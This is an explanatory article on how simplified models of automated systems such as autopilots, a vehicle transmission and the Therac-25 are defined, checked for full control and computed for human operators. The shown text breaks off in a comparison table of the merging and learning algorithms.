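# Simplified Models of Automated Systems for Human Operators: How They Are Learned, How Faithful They Are and Whether They Help

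## Why do operators need a simplified model of the machine they run?

A simplified model of an automated system is a short description of how the system behaves, made for the operators who supervise or control it while it runs. Operators include pilots, drivers, technicians at treatment machines and, more recently, people who direct AI agents. They rely on what they have picked up from displays, manuals, training and experience, which is far less than a full description of the machine would contain. Research on simplified models looks for ways, preferably automatic, to produce a description that is small enough to learn and still good enough to act on.

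The subject grew out of two fields. Human factors specialists, who study people at work with machines, investigated accidents in which crews had misunderstood their equipment. From the mid-1980s, computer scientists applied formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, to the same problem. Asaf Degani of NASA's Ames Research Center and Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, then set out to derive from the autopilot's logic what a pilot has to know.

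### One input, two outcomes

Degani and Heymann, in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, describe a routine climb in a modern airliner. At 5,000 feet, the pilot sets 9,000 feet in the altitude window of the control panel and engages the vertical-speed mode, in which the aircraft climbs at a chosen rate. Before the aircraft reaches 9,000 feet, the autopilot switches by itself to its capture mode, which flattens the climb along a parabola so that the aircraft levels off at the selected altitude. The switch happens at 7,000 feet in this example, but the switching point varies between flights with the aircraft's climb rate, altitude and acceleration, and the pilot cannot know it in advance.

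An aircraft is climbing through 8,500 feet when an air traffic controller tells the crew to descend. The autopilot began its altitude capture at 7,000 feet, and its response depends on whether the new altitude is above or below that point. If the pilot dials in 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends and levels off there. If the pilot dials in 6,000 feet, the autopilot cancels the capture and the aircraft keeps climbing at its current vertical speed, with no altitude at which it will stop.

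A crew reported such a case to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They were climbing through 26,500 feet toward 27,000 when the controller cleared them down to 24,000. The autopilot had already entered its capture mode. The first officer selected 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, too gently for either pilot to notice. No altitude warning sounded. They found out at 28,500 feet, when the controller asked for their altitude.

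According to Degani and Heymann, almost no pilots knew the rule, which was missing from the manual, ground school and the supervised flights that follow. A pilot who had been taught it would still need the figure of 7,000 feet, which no display shows. The pilot would have to be looking at the altitude tape when the mode changed, and then remember the number. Unless the autopilot is redesigned, the remedy is to change the display. It could show the altitude at which capture began and leave the pilot to make the comparison, or it could give a yes-or-no indication of whether the aircraft will capture the new setting. With that indication, the pilot would not need the parabola, the formula behind it or the 7,000-foot figure to do the task.

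### Automation surprise and mode confusion

An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its operator did not expect. *Learning System Abstractions for Human Operators* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who unknowingly engages the cruise control and whose car then behaves strangely.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws together a long series of interviews, surveys and simulator studies on how such surprises come about in cockpits. First, the automation starts doing something other than what the crew thinks it is doing, perhaps because of a wrong entry or a mode change that no pilot commanded. In most cases the crew doesn't notice this on the displays and finds out only from the aircraft's movement, for instance when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled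 off. By then there may be little time left to recover.

Woods and Sarter found that surprise is most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's understanding of it has gaps, and feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak. The altitude case meets all three conditions. It is worse than their usual pattern in one respect, because the climb was too slight to notice from the aircraft's movement.

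Mode confusion is an automation surprise in which the operator believes the machine is in a different mode from its actual one. The crew at 26,500 feet first made a wrong prediction and then fell into mode confusion, believing the aircraft was climbing to an assigned altitude when it was in an open-ended climb. A deadlier example is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that could deliver an electron beam or X-rays. A device called a spreader had to be in place for X-rays. *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, 2013) recounts the fatal sequence from a model by Bolton and colleagues. The operator pressed the X-ray key by mistake, went back, selected the electron beam and fired. The beam took eight seconds to change over, so an operator who corrected the mistake and fired in less time gave the patient X-rays without the spreader in place.

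The Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, had a hidden condition like the one in the altitude case. An electric motor trims the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose. Barshi, Degani and colleagues show in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that when a faulty autopilot drives the trim nose-down, pulling back on the control column stops the motor. When MCAS, a program introduced with the MAX, drives the trim nose-down, pulling back does not stop the motor, because MCAS disables the switch that the column operates. A pilot who cannot tell which of the two is moving the trim cannot tell whether pulling will help, so the system looks random to the pilot even though it is fully predictable to its designer.

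The crew of the Indonesian flight did not know that MCAS existed. The captain nevertheless kept countering it with the thumb switch on the yoke, but never said what he was doing. After 21 activations he handed over to the first officer, who did not trim enough to hold the aircraft. The crew's lack of a model of MCAS does not explain the whole accident. Barshi and colleagues stress that the confusion began before MCAS became active, with a false stall warning on the captain's side and contradictory alerts, and that fear and noise would have limited what either pilot could work out.

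### The machine, the operator's beliefs and the description in between

These cases involve several descriptions of one machine. The *system model* describes every state the machine can be in and everything that can happen in each state. It may leave out some physics, but analysts treat it as the truth about the machine. The *mental model* is what an operator actually believes about how the machine behaves. It changes as the operator learns and forgets, and Barshi and colleagues add that fatigue and stress degrade it. The *simplified model* is a smaller description, derived from the system model and meant for the operator, who receives it through an interface, a manual, a training course or an explanation. Combéfis and colleagues call it an abstraction. In the later thesis, Combéfis calls it a conceptual model and describes it as a kind of ideal mental model, the one an operator ought to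 have.

A good simplified model does not guarantee a good mental model, because people may misread the simplified model or never learn it. The display also matters. Degani and Heymann treat the pilot's knowledge and the display as separate requirements that must each be adequate for the task, and neither was adequate in the altitude case.

Operators need a simplified model partly because there is too little time to teach them the full system model. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took longer to teach than the time airlines had for training, and that pilots learned some basic modes in training and the rest in service. Operators therefore end up with a simplified model even if nobody designs one. In that case, it consists of what the course covered and what the pilot has happened to encounter since.

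The same problem arises with a trained AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks and whose behaviour comes from training instead of rules engineers wrote. An analyst can take the system model of an autopilot from its readable design, but a trained agent has no such design, so a simplified model of it has to come largely from watching what it does.

### State machines and kinds of event

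Comparing a simplified model with a machine requires describing both in the same notation. For autopilots, this is usually a state machine, which is a set of states and labelled transitions between them. For example, "if the pilot presses this button in cruise mode, the aircraft goes to descent mode" is one transition, drawn as an arrow in a diagram. State machines suit autopilots because, according to Degani and Heymann, more than 80 percent of the code in modern flight control systems consists of logical statements like this one, and the rest consists of continuous equations.

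Combéfis sorts the labels on the arrows by two questions: whether the operator can see the event, and whether the operator brings it about.

- A *command* is an event the operator triggers.
- An *observation* is an event the machine triggers and the operator perceives.
- An *internal action* is an event the operator neither triggers nor perceives.

When a customer uses a coffee machine, inserting a coin is a command and the arrival of the coffee is an observation. In between, the machine checks whether any coffee is left. This check is an internal action, which the customer can learn about only from what the machine does next.

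Formally, a state machine of this kind consists of a finite set of states *S*, a starting state *s*₀ in *S*, a set of commands *L*c, a separate set of observations *L*o, and a set of transitions. Each transition is a triple (*s*, *a*, *s*′), meaning that the event *a* can occur in state *s* and takes the machine to state *s*′. The event *a* is a command, an observation or the symbol τ, which stands for any internal action. This description treats events as instantaneous and does not specify how long the machine stays in a state, which loses important information in some cases. For example, it represents the eight seconds of the Therac-25 only as an internal action that has or has not happened yet, although this is still enough to reveal the danger.

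Once the machine and the operator's beliefs about it are both described as state machines, a computer can search for mismatches between them. Rushby (2002), in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises*, used a model checker, a program that exhaustively searches a system's reachable states, to find scenarios in which the machine and the mental model diverge. Rushby also worked from Degani's published descriptions of the altitude-capture autopilot on one of the most widely deployed airliner types, an example that required modeling more of the aircraft's motion than earlier ones had.

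### The vehicle transmission

Autopilots are too large to reason about on paper, so papers in the formal literature often use a small example from Heymann and Degani, the semi-automatic transmission of a large vehicle. The transmission has eight states across three levels, low, medium and high. The driver's commands are the two lever movements, *push-up* and *pull-down*. Within a level, the gearbox shifts automatically as the speed changes. These shifts, *up* and *down*, are observations because the driver can hear the engine change pitch. The vehicle starts in low-1.

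| Level | States | Effect of pushing the lever up |
|---|---|---|
| Low | low-1, low-2, low-3 | From low-1 or low-2 to medium; from low-3 to high |
| Medium | medium-1, medium-2 | To high |
| High | high-1, high-2, high-3 | Not available |

Pulling the lever down lowers the level, but this is not available in low. The automatic shifts run in order. For example, *up* takes the gearbox from low-1 to low-2, then low-3, and *down* takes it back.

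A model with only three positions, low, medium and high, is not enough to predict how this gearbox will shift. Pushing the lever in low sometimes leads to medium and sometimes to high, and a driver who knows only "I am in low" cannot tell which will happen. As in the altitude case, the same command can have two results, depending on a condition missing from the operator's model. Here, though, the driver can work out the condition. A driver who has counted the shifts by ear knows whether the gearbox is in low-3, as long as the engine is always audible. How much a driver must remember about the eight states depends on the requirements for the simplified model. The main requirement in this literature is full control, which roughly means that the operator always knows which commands are available and is never surprised by an observation.

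### Fidelity and usefulness

A simplified model can be good or bad in two ways. The first is *fidelity*, which is how closely the model agrees with the system it describes, by a stated measure and over stated situations. Fidelity depends on both the measure and the situations chosen. For example, the three-position picture of the gearbox has the rule that a push moves the vehicle up one level. A push is possible in five of the eight states, and the rule gives the right level in four of them. But for a driver who habitually waits until low-3 before pushing, the rule is wrong on every push out of low.

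*Usefulness* is how much a simplified model improves what a person can do, such as predict, check or control the system. Because usefulness depends on the person and the task, comparing the model with the machine cannot establish it. Measuring it requires comparing how people perform with and without the model.

People's theories of the household thermostat suggest that a model can be useful even when it is wrong. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) identified two such theories from in-depth interviews about home heating. The feedback theory holds that the thermostat senses the room temperature and turns the furnace on and off to keep it at the setting. The valve theory holds that the thermostat works like a tap, with a higher setting making more heat flow. For an ordinary furnace, which is either on or off, the feedback theory is close to the truth and the valve theory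 is wrong. Yet Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 percent of Americans held the valve theory, and judged that it may work very well for them from day to day.

Turning the heat down at night saves fuel because a cooler house loses less heat to the outside. The blog post *thermostats mental models and physics* (2013) observes that the valve theory explains this saving more readily than the feedback theory does, since a lower setting means less heat and so less fuel. Somebody with the feedback theory may reason that the furnace must make up in the morning whatever it saved overnight, and leave the setting alone. The feedback theory does not imply that mistake, but it does not rule it out, because it leaves out how houses lose heat. The valve theory loses its advantage when a person comes home to a cold house and turns the dial far past the temperature they want, hoping to warm the rooms faster.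 An on-off furnace will not heat the rooms any faster, and the house will later overheat.

Kempton's judgement comes from comparing what each theory predicts with what people normally do to their thermostats, not from a trial comparing the fuel bills of households with different theories. A person's theory can also become more or less faithful when the machine changes, even if the theory stays the same. The blogger had a newer furnace with a modulating valve, which varies the flow of gas, and remarked that the valve theory "makes a comeback" with this machine.

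## What must a simplified model keep for the operator to stay in control?

The vehicle transmission has eight states, and a driver would like to remember fewer. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani require the shorter description to be correct, so that an operator who relies on it can carry out the required tasks reliably, and succinct, with as few states and events to track as possible. Correctness comes first but is not enough, since a complete description of the machine would be correct without being shorter. Both requirements concern what information the operator gets and when, not how a screen should present it.

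### Specification classes and the three faults

A model can be judged correct only after someone decides which differences between machine states matter. In Heymann and Degani's method, the designer sorts the states into *specification classes*. The operator must always know which class the machine is in and which class it will enter next, but need not tell apart the states within a class. For the transmission, the classes are the three levels. A driver has to know that the gearbox is in low, but needs to know whether it is in low-1 or low-2 only if that changes which level comes next.

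The method takes these classes as given, so it cannot detect a bad choice of them. If the designers of the altitude-capture autopilot had put the capture mode and the vertical-speed mode into one class called "climbing", the method would have accepted as correct a display that hid the difference between the two.

To check a candidate model, an analyst runs it side by side with the machine. Every event that the operator can perceive moves both of them. The pair of states they reach is a *composite state*, such as "low-2, Low", with the machine's state first and the model's second. A program can visit every composite state within reach and look for faults. Combéfis lists three that Heymann and Degani want to exclude:

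- In an *error state*, the machine is in one mode and the operator's model is in another.
- In a *restricting state*, the operator could trigger a mode change that is missing from the model.
- In an *augmenting state*, the model contains an action that the machine will not accept.

Heymann and Degani also describe a *blocking state*, in which the display announces an event for which the model has no transition.

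### Two gearbox models that fail

The shortest candidate has three states, one each for Low, Medium and High. It fails because a push from Low sometimes leads to Medium and sometimes to High. If the driver assumes that each push moves up one level, a push in low-3 produces the composite state "high-1, Medium", in which the machine is in high-1 but the driver believes it is in Medium. This mismatch makes it an error state. It is also an augmenting state, because the driver believes another push is available when the lever will go no further.

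Heymann and Degani's second candidate model splits Low in two and lets the driver follow the automatic shifts as well. In Low-1 a push should lead to Medium, and in Low-2 to High. The vehicle starts in low-1 and the model in Low-1. As the vehicle gathers speed, the gearbox shifts up once, the driver hears it, and the model moves to Low-2. But the gearbox is now in low-2, where a push still leads to medium. The driver pushes the lever expecting High, and the result is the composite state "medium-1, High". This is an error state because the vehicle is in medium while the model is in High. It is also a restricting state, because the lever could go up once more but the driver's model has no push in High.

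Redrawing the arrows between the two Low states does not help. A push should give Medium after one upshift and High after two, so the model has to distinguish one upshift from two. If the first upshift moves it to Low-2, the prediction is wrong after one upshift. If the first upshift leaves it in Low-1, the second does too, because the same event occurs in the same state, and the prediction is wrong after two.

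### Five states are enough

With three Low states, the model works.

| Model state | Gearbox states it covers | Pushing the lever up | Automatic shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-a | low-1 | To Medium | *Up* to Low-b |
| Low-b | low-2 | To Medium | *Up* to Low-c, *down* to Low-a |
| Low-c | low-3 | To High | *Down* to Low-b |
| Medium | medium-1, medium-2 | To High | *Up* or *down*, no change |
| High | high-1, high-2, high-3 | Not available | *Up* or *down*, no change |

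Low-a and Low-b have to stay separate because, although a push leads to Medium from both, one more upshift makes them differ. The two medium states can merge because no later lever movement will reveal which of them the gearbox was in. A push from either leads to High, and a pull from either leads to the same low state. The saving in this example is modest, from eight states to five, and three of the five are needed only to predict the result of a single command.

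### Full control

In *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, Combéfis and Pecheur (2009) give a test called *full control* that does not need the designer's classes. It compares the events possible in the machine with those possible in the simplified model at each moment. They compute the five-state model above with an algorithm based on this test.

Let σ be any sequence of commands and observations that both the machine and the model can go through. Let *s* be a state the machine may have reached after σ, and *h* the state of the model. Write *A*c for the set of commands possible in a state and *A*o for the set of possible observations. The model allows full control of the machine if, for every such σ,

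*A*c(*s*) = *A*c(*h*) and *A*o(*s*) ⊆ *A*o(*h*).

The operator then knows exactly which commands are possible and is prepared for at least every possible observation. A command or observation counts as possible even if it becomes available only after some internal action, so the operator may have to wait before a command works.

Machine and model can disagree in four ways, and the definition forbids three of them.

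| | Possible in the machine, missing from the model | In the model, impossible in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The operator leaves an existing function unused. Forbidden. | The operator acts and the expected reaction never comes. Forbidden. |
| Observation | The machine does something the operator did not foresee. Forbidden. | The operator is ready for an event that does not come. Allowed. |

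Observations get the looser rule because the machine decides when they happen. In medium-1 the gearbox can only shift up, while the state Medium in the model allows both shifts. A driver who is ready for a downshift that cannot happen yet is not harmed, and tolerating this mismatch allows the two medium states to merge. Combéfis and Pecheur suggest treating an event that never occurs as one that the machine delays indefinitely. This is less reassuring when people rely on a warning. A crew may keep climbing because no altitude alert has sounded, and a simplified model would still satisfy the rule if it allowed an alert that the machine could not give.

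The equality for commands is stricter than needed to avoid surprise, because an operator who doesn't know about a function is never surprised by it. Combéfis still forbids leaving commands out of the model, so that the operator can use everything the machine offers, but also studies a variant, *symmetric full control*, that permits it. Under this variant, all machines with the same observations have the same smallest adequate model, which has one state, a loop for each observation and no commands. This model is adequate because an operator who expects every possible observation and never gives a command cannot be surprised. Without the equality, a search for the smallest model would therefore produce nothing worth teaching.

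Requiring the simplified model to allow exactly the same commands as the machine can make the model larger, and how much larger depends partly on how the analyst describes the machine. Combéfis and Pecheur modelled a domestic air conditioner from its user manual, with 154 states and five temperature settings. The smallest adequate model for the operator has 27 states and must include the current setting, because the "up" key is not available at the highest setting and "down" is not available at the lowest. If the analyst describes those keys on the same appliance as available but without effect at these limits, the operator no longer needs to know the setting.

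### Neighbouring tests

A simpler requirement would be trace inclusion, which means that every sequence of events the machine can produce must also be possible in the model. Full control implies trace inclusion, but trace inclusion does not imply full control. For example, a one-state model of the gearbox in which every lever movement and every shift is always possible contains all the gearbox's sequences, but a driver who learned it would still push the lever in high.

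Software testers use a more similar relation, input-output conformance, to compare a program with its specification. After any sequence in the specification, the program may produce only outputs that the specification allows at that point. If we treat the machine as the program and the simplified model as the specification, this requirement resembles the rule on observations. However, conformance sets no condition on inputs, so it would accept a model that leaves out commands. It also counts silence as an output, so a machine that stays silent where the model allows only a signal fails conformance but can satisfy full control.

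Combéfis applied the full-control test to a written manual, using a published example of a microwave oven. One state machine represented the cooking instructions and another represented the oven's specification. The checker first reported that the instructions did not mention opening the door before cooking, which the manual covers elsewhere. After that was fixed, it reported that they omitted the signal at the end of cooking, and then the use of Stop after entering a time.

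The last fault was more serious. If a user opens the door during cooking, the oven resumes by itself as soon as the door closes, but according to the instructions the user must also press Start. The manual gives the correct rule in another sentence, so a reader could believe either version.

### Machines for which no adequate model exists

Some machines cannot have a full-control model. Combéfis gives the example of a television decoder that the user switches on with a button. The decoder then tries to connect to the internet without showing whether it has succeeded. The button for the first channel works if the decoder has connected, and otherwise no button works. In both cases the user has seen only a single press of the power button, so the simplified model is in the same state. That state either includes the channel button or does not, so it is wrong for one of the two outcomes.

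*Full-control determinism* rules out such cases. It holds if, for every sequence σ of commands and observations, all states the machine may have reached after σ have the same possible commands. When it fails, some sequence σ can lead to two states *s* and *s*′ with *A*c(*s*) ≠ *A*c(*s*′), so no single set *A*c(*h*) can equal both.

When the condition holds, an adequate model always exists and is simple to construct. After each sequence, the analyst groups all the states the machine might be in into one state of the model. The states in a group all allow the same commands, and the group allows every observation that any of them allows, so the model meets both parts of the definition. It may be much larger than the smallest adequate model.

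Some uncertainty is harmless. In an extended version of the coffee machine, inserting a coin leads either to coffee or to an alert that the machine is empty. The customer cannot predict which, but both are observations, and one state of the model can allow for either.

The decoder needs a new signal, such as a light that comes on when the connection succeeds. According to Combéfis, extra observations can always repair such a failure, although each one gives the operator another thing to watch. Combéfis also concedes that a well-trained operator who knows about the uncertainty could avoid the doubtful command and run the machine safely. The framework does not account for this possibility, so a machine that fails the test is not necessarily dangerous.

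### Adding modes

Full control alone may leave an operator ignorant of what the machine is doing. If every command is available in every state, a single-state model is enough for full control, whatever the commands do. The gearbox needs five states only because the lever is blocked at the top and bottom levels. If the lever could always move, with no effect at either end, one state would be enough, and the driver would know nothing about the levels.

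Combéfis and Pecheur address this difficulty with a second property. The designer assigns a mode to every machine state, and after every shared sequence the model and the machine must be in the same mode. Neither property implies the other. For example, one of their gearbox models never gives the wrong level but has no transition for a push that follows two upshifts.

Combéfis later found a way to check both properties at once. The method gives each state a fictitious command named after its mode, so the commands can match only if the modes do too. Combéfis tried this on a 68-state model of the Therac-25. The check first failed after the operator had selected X-rays, confirmed and fired, because the machine then resets the beam by itself and the operator cannot know whether it has done so. Once the reset was made visible, there was an adequate model with 12 states. When Combéfis instead hid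 the eight-second changeover, the check failed on a sequence in which the operator selects X-rays, corrects to the electron beam and corrects back, because the beam may then be in either mode.

The alarm about the reset may be false, since an operator may not care about the beam's mode once treatment is over. The method cannot express this, because every state has exactly one mode and the designer cannot mark a mode as unimportant. It also has the same problem as specification classes, since a difference that the designer did not recognise as a mode stays hidden.

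### Adding displays

The basic definition ignores the panels that operators read. *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) attaches a displayed value to each machine state. Each action in the simplified model then has a condition on that value, as in "press this button if the light is green". A display can make up for a machine's lack of full-control determinism, provided that states with different commands show different values.

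A display can also shrink the model. The model of the microwave oven needs eight states if the operator sees nothing, and four if the operator can see whether the door is open. Combéfis found a less regular pattern in a simplified fragment of a Boeing 777 autopilot. Its model had 25 states when the only visible variable was one that never changed. Making the target airspeed visible reduced this to 21, but making the selected lateral target visible raised it to 146. With all the variables visible, the model needed only one state, but that state had 10,270 transitions that depended on 1,425 different combinations of displayed values, and no pilot could learn it. When a display carries part of the information, the number of states is therefore a poor measure of how much the operator has to learn.

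The extension assumes that the operator reads the display and acts in a single step, so the machine cannot change in between. It also assumes that the operator forgets earlier readings, so the method finds no adequate model if the display changes and then changes back while the available commands change, even though somebody who had watched throughout could tell the difference.

### Adding tasks

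An operator may want only some of the system's functions. Combéfis describes a task as another state machine and reverses the two rules to check whether the system supports it. Every command in the task must be possible in the system, and the observations must match exactly. A lamp that can burn out does not support the task "switch on, then fade out", because the task does not allow for the bulb burning out.

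With symmetric full control, an analyst can start from a task, such as switching on a radio and scanning for a station, and add only what the user must be ready for, which in this case is that the radio finds a station or reaches the end of the band. The user does not have to learn the other commands. Combéfis leaves open how to compute the smallest such addition. A task in this sense is also only a pattern of events, so it does not record what the operator wants to achieve or which of two conflicting goals should take priority.

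### Probability, time, reasons and missed signals

None of these extensions includes probabilities. An observation that occurs once in a million flights counts as much as one that occurs on every flight, and a model that is wrong in one rare case fails just as a useless one does. The extensions also leave out timing, so the definition treats a command as possible however long the operator must wait for it. The model doesn't include reasons either. A driver can learn from it that a push from Low-c leads to High, but not why the gearbox works that way, which could matter when a fault makes the gearbox behave in a way the system model does not cover.

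The guarantee also holds only for an operator who follows the model exactly and perceives every observation. Combéfis and colleagues state that they do not model an operator who gets distracted and misses one. In the gearbox example, a driver who does not hear the second upshift believes the vehicle is in Low-b when it is in low-3, pushes the lever for Medium and gets High. Combéfis and Pecheur proposed studying imperfect users with limited memory in later work. Combéfis also proposed introducing deliberate errors into an adequate model to see how much control the operator loses with each one, but did not carry this out.

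## How is the smallest adequate model computed or learned from the system?

The transmission has so few states that a person can find its five-state model by trial and error, but a machine with thousands of states needs an algorithm. Researchers have either merged machine states that the operator does not need to tell apart, or started with a tiny model, tested it against the system model, and enlarged it each time it proved wrong. In both cases, they look for the model with the fewest states that still allows full control, so that the operator always knows exactly which commands are possible and is ready for every observation.

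### Merging states with a table

Heymann and Degani's algorithm uses a *merger table*, which has one cell for every pair of machine states and records whether the two can share a state in the operator's model. The gearbox has eight states, so its table has 28 cells. Combéfis traces the method to Paull and Unger's 1959 work on simplifying switching functions.

The program first crosses out every pair whose states allow different commands. The lever can go only up from low, only down from high, and either way from medium, so states from different levels can never merge. This removes 21 of the 28 pairs. Heymann and Degani instead cross out pairs from different specification classes, but their classes for the gearbox are the three levels, so the result is the same.

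The program checks each of the seven remaining pairs of states. If any event that both states allow leads to a pair already crossed out, the program crosses out the pair it is checking too. It repeats these checks until a full pass crosses out no more pairs.

| Pair | Where the shared events lead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| low-1, low-3 | Push: medium from one, high from the other | Crossed out |
| low-2, low-3 | Push: medium from one, high from the other | Crossed out |
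| low-1, low-2 | Push: medium from both. *Up*: low-2 and low-3 | Crossed out one pass later |
| medium-1, medium-2 | Push: high from both. Pull: the same low state | Compatible |
| high-1, high-2 | Pull: medium from both. *Up*: high-2 and high-3 | Compatible |
| high-2, high-3 | Pull: medium from both. *Down*: high-1 and high-2 | Compatible |
| high-1, high-3 | Pull: medium from both | Compatible |

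The program separates low-1 from low-2 only on the later pass, because the same upshift takes low-1 to low-2 and low-2 to low-3, and by then it has crossed out the pair of low-2 and low-3. The four compatible pairs depend only on one another, so no later pass can remove them. The two medium states allow different shifts, but this does not make them incompatible, because full control allows extra observations.

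The program then groups the states so that every pair within a group is compatible. The gearbox has five such groups: each low state alone, the two medium states, and the three high states. These groups do not overlap, so each one becomes a state of the finished model.

In other machines, a state may fit into several groups, and the program has to choose among them. The chosen groups must cover every state, and each event must take all the members of a group into a single group. Combéfis works through a seven-state example in which three groups cover all the states, but one event takes members of the same group to states that don't all belong to one group. The smallest model therefore has four groups.

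The table also grows quickly. A video recorder with 3,352 states, one of the machines in the experiments below, has about 5.6 million pairs.

### Splitting groups instead

Combéfis and Pecheur's 2009 algorithm works in the opposite direction. It uses *partition refinement*, adapted from Paige and Tarjan's 1987 algorithm. This method begins with a few large groups and splits them only when necessary. Before refinement starts, the algorithm removes internal actions and adds a direct transition wherever a command or observation can occur with internal actions before or after it. The added transitions keep the operator's possible experiences the same.

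For the gearbox, the program starts with three groups, low, medium and high, one for each set of available commands. A push takes low-1 and low-2 to the medium group but low-3 to the high group, so the program splits off low-3. An upshift then takes low-1 to low-2, which is in the same group, but low-2 to low-3, which is now in a different one, so the program separates low-1 from low-2. After these two splits, whenever an event is possible in several members of a group, it takes them all to the same group, so the program stops with the five groups from the merger table.

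The number of splits is at most the number of machine states minus the number of initial groups. Combéfis shows that if the program never has to choose where to put a state, its running time grows at most in proportion to the number of states times the number of transitions.

States can sometimes be merged in more than one way, because the operator's model may include observations that the machine never produces in a given state. In one of Combéfis's examples, three commands lead from a starting state to states B, C and D. Suppose the machine can beep in B and D but not in C, and that the beep in B leads to a state where the only command is "stop", while the beep in D leads to one where the only command is "reset". B and D must stay separate, because an operator who merged them would not know which command was available after the beep. C can merge with either B or D, because it is harmless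 for the operator to be ready for a beep that never comes.

B is similar to C, and C is similar to D, but B is not similar to D, so similarity between states is not *transitive*. Partition refinement works best when there is exactly one way to divide the states into groups of similar states. Here, once the program has separated B from D, C could go in either group.

The choice doesn't matter in this example, because both options give a five-state model. In a variant, one command can lead from the starting state to either C or D. If the program puts C with B, this command leads to two different groups. To fix this, the program would have to split the starting state, which is impossible, so it stops and wrongly reports that the machine has no adequate model.

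Trying every possible split avoids such false alarms but can take exponential time. Even then, the program may miss the smallest model, because in some machines one state has to belong to two groups, depending on how the machine reached it, and no division into separate groups allows that.

### Learning by queries

Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, published in 1987, reconstructs an unknown state machine from answers to questions about it. One program, the *learner*, sends the questions to another, the *teacher*. In a *membership query*, the learner sends a sequence of events and the teacher replies whether the unknown machine allows it. In a *conjecture*, the learner sends a complete candidate machine, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a *counterexample*, a sequence that one machine allows and the other does not.

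The learner stores the answers in a table, with sequences of events as rows and possible continuations as columns. Each cell records whether the machine allows the row's sequence followed by the column's. If two sequences have identical rows, the learner assumes that they lead to the same state. Before it makes a conjecture, the table must meet two conditions:

- It must be *closed*: adding one event to a sequence that represents a state must give a row that matches an existing state. If it does not, the learner has found a new state.
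- It must be *consistent*: if two such sequences have identical rows, their rows must still be identical after the same next event. If they are not, the learner adds a column that tells the two sequences apart.

Each counterexample adds sequences to the table. Each conjecture has more states than the one before, and every wrong conjecture has fewer states than the smallest correct machine. If that machine has *n* states, L\* therefore finds it after at most *n* conjectures.

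Combéfis and colleagues adapted L\* to full control in 2011. Yes and no are not enough as answers, because some observations are optional in the operator's model. They therefore drew on a version by Chen and colleagues with a third answer, *don't care*. Their teacher program answers a membership query by running the sequence on the system model:

- The answer is *no* if the sequence contains a command that the machine may refuse. An example is pulling the lever down at the start, when the gearbox is in low-1.
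- The answer is *yes* if the machine can perform the whole sequence without such a refusal. An example is pushing the lever up at the start.
- The answer is *don't care* if the sequence contains an observation that cannot occur at that point. An example is a push followed by a downshift, since the push takes the gearbox to medium-1, where it can only shift up.

If the answer for a sequence is *no* or *don't care*, every extension of that sequence has the same answer, so the program can store the result and skip those queries.

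### Checking a conjecture

Each state of a conjecture is marked as accepting, rejecting or don't-care. The conjecture thus represents a family of ordinary models that differ in which optional sequences they include. The teacher checks the two extremes of this family, the model that includes all the optional sequences and the model that includes none.

The teacher first treats all the don't-care states as accepting, which gives the most permissive model. It runs this model alongside the machine and searches for a command that the model allows but the machine does not. The teacher then treats all the don't-care states as rejecting, which gives the strictest model, and searches for a command or observation that the machine allows but the model does not. If neither search finds anything, every model in the family allows full control.

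One intermediate conjecture for the gearbox had four states, including a rejecting state and a don't-care state. It failed the second check on the sequence *up, up, down, down*. The gearbox can perform this sequence by shifting from low-1 to low-3 and back, but the sequence ended in the conjecture's don't-care state, so the strictest model excluded it. The learner used the sequence to refine its table and continued.

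The final conjecture for the gearbox has ten states: the machine's own eight, one rejecting state and one don't-care state. The reduction to five comes only in the last step, when the program uses the merger-table method again and settles the optional sequences in whatever way lets it merge the most states. An accepting state can never merge with a rejecting one, but a don't-care state can merge with either if the states they lead to are also compatible.

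The program finds all the compatible groups before choosing among them, so it can handle overlapping groups, which partition refinement cannot do reliably. Choosing the smallest suitable set of groups is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. In the 2011 experiments, however, this step always took less than a tenth of the running time.

Chen's version also checks that the conjecture covers every adequate model. Combéfis and colleagues left out this check, which can require a conversion of the system model that takes a lot of computation. Without the check, the program may fail to find a smaller model, although they report that this did not happen in their examples.

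### What a failed run reveals

To see how learning copes with an ambiguous machine, one for which no adequate model exists, Combéfis and colleagues changed the gearbox so that the shift from low-2 to low-3 became silent. The program stopped and reported this sequence:

*up, down, down, down, up, push, up, pull, pull*

If the gearbox has silently reached low-3 before the push, the push takes it to high, and the driver can pull the lever down twice. If it is still in low-2, the push takes it to medium, and only one pull is possible. The teacher's two kinds of answer therefore conflict. The conjecture check returns the sequence as one the model should include, because the machine can perform it, but the membership query returns *no*, because the machine may not allow the last pull. The learner cannot satisfy both, so it reports the sequence with the model it has built so far.

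The sequence is longer than necessary. After one upshift and one push, the gearbox may already be in medium, where another push is possible, or in high, where it is not. The program found a longer sequence because it follows each path as far as it can before trying others. A breadth-first search would find the shortest sequence.

In 2011, Combéfis and colleagues presented this diagnosis as an advantage over partition refinement, which gave no useful information when it failed. But in the later thesis, Combéfis explains that partition refinement can also identify the command that leads to two groups and find a path to the state where this happens, although this may be a false alarm if the program made a bad split earlier.

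A completed learning run also does not prove that the machine is unambiguous. For one small ambiguous machine in the thesis, the learner finished normally but produced a two-state model that does not allow full control. An analyst who wants to be certain has to test for ambiguity separately.

### How the two methods compare

Combéfis and colleagues ran both methods on seven system models in 2011. The smallest adequate models were mostly tiny.

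| Machine | States in the machine | States in the smallest model found | Time by partition refinement | Time by learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 8 | 5 | 0.01 s | 0.09 s |
| Air conditioner | 154 | 27 | 0.18 s | 6.3 s |
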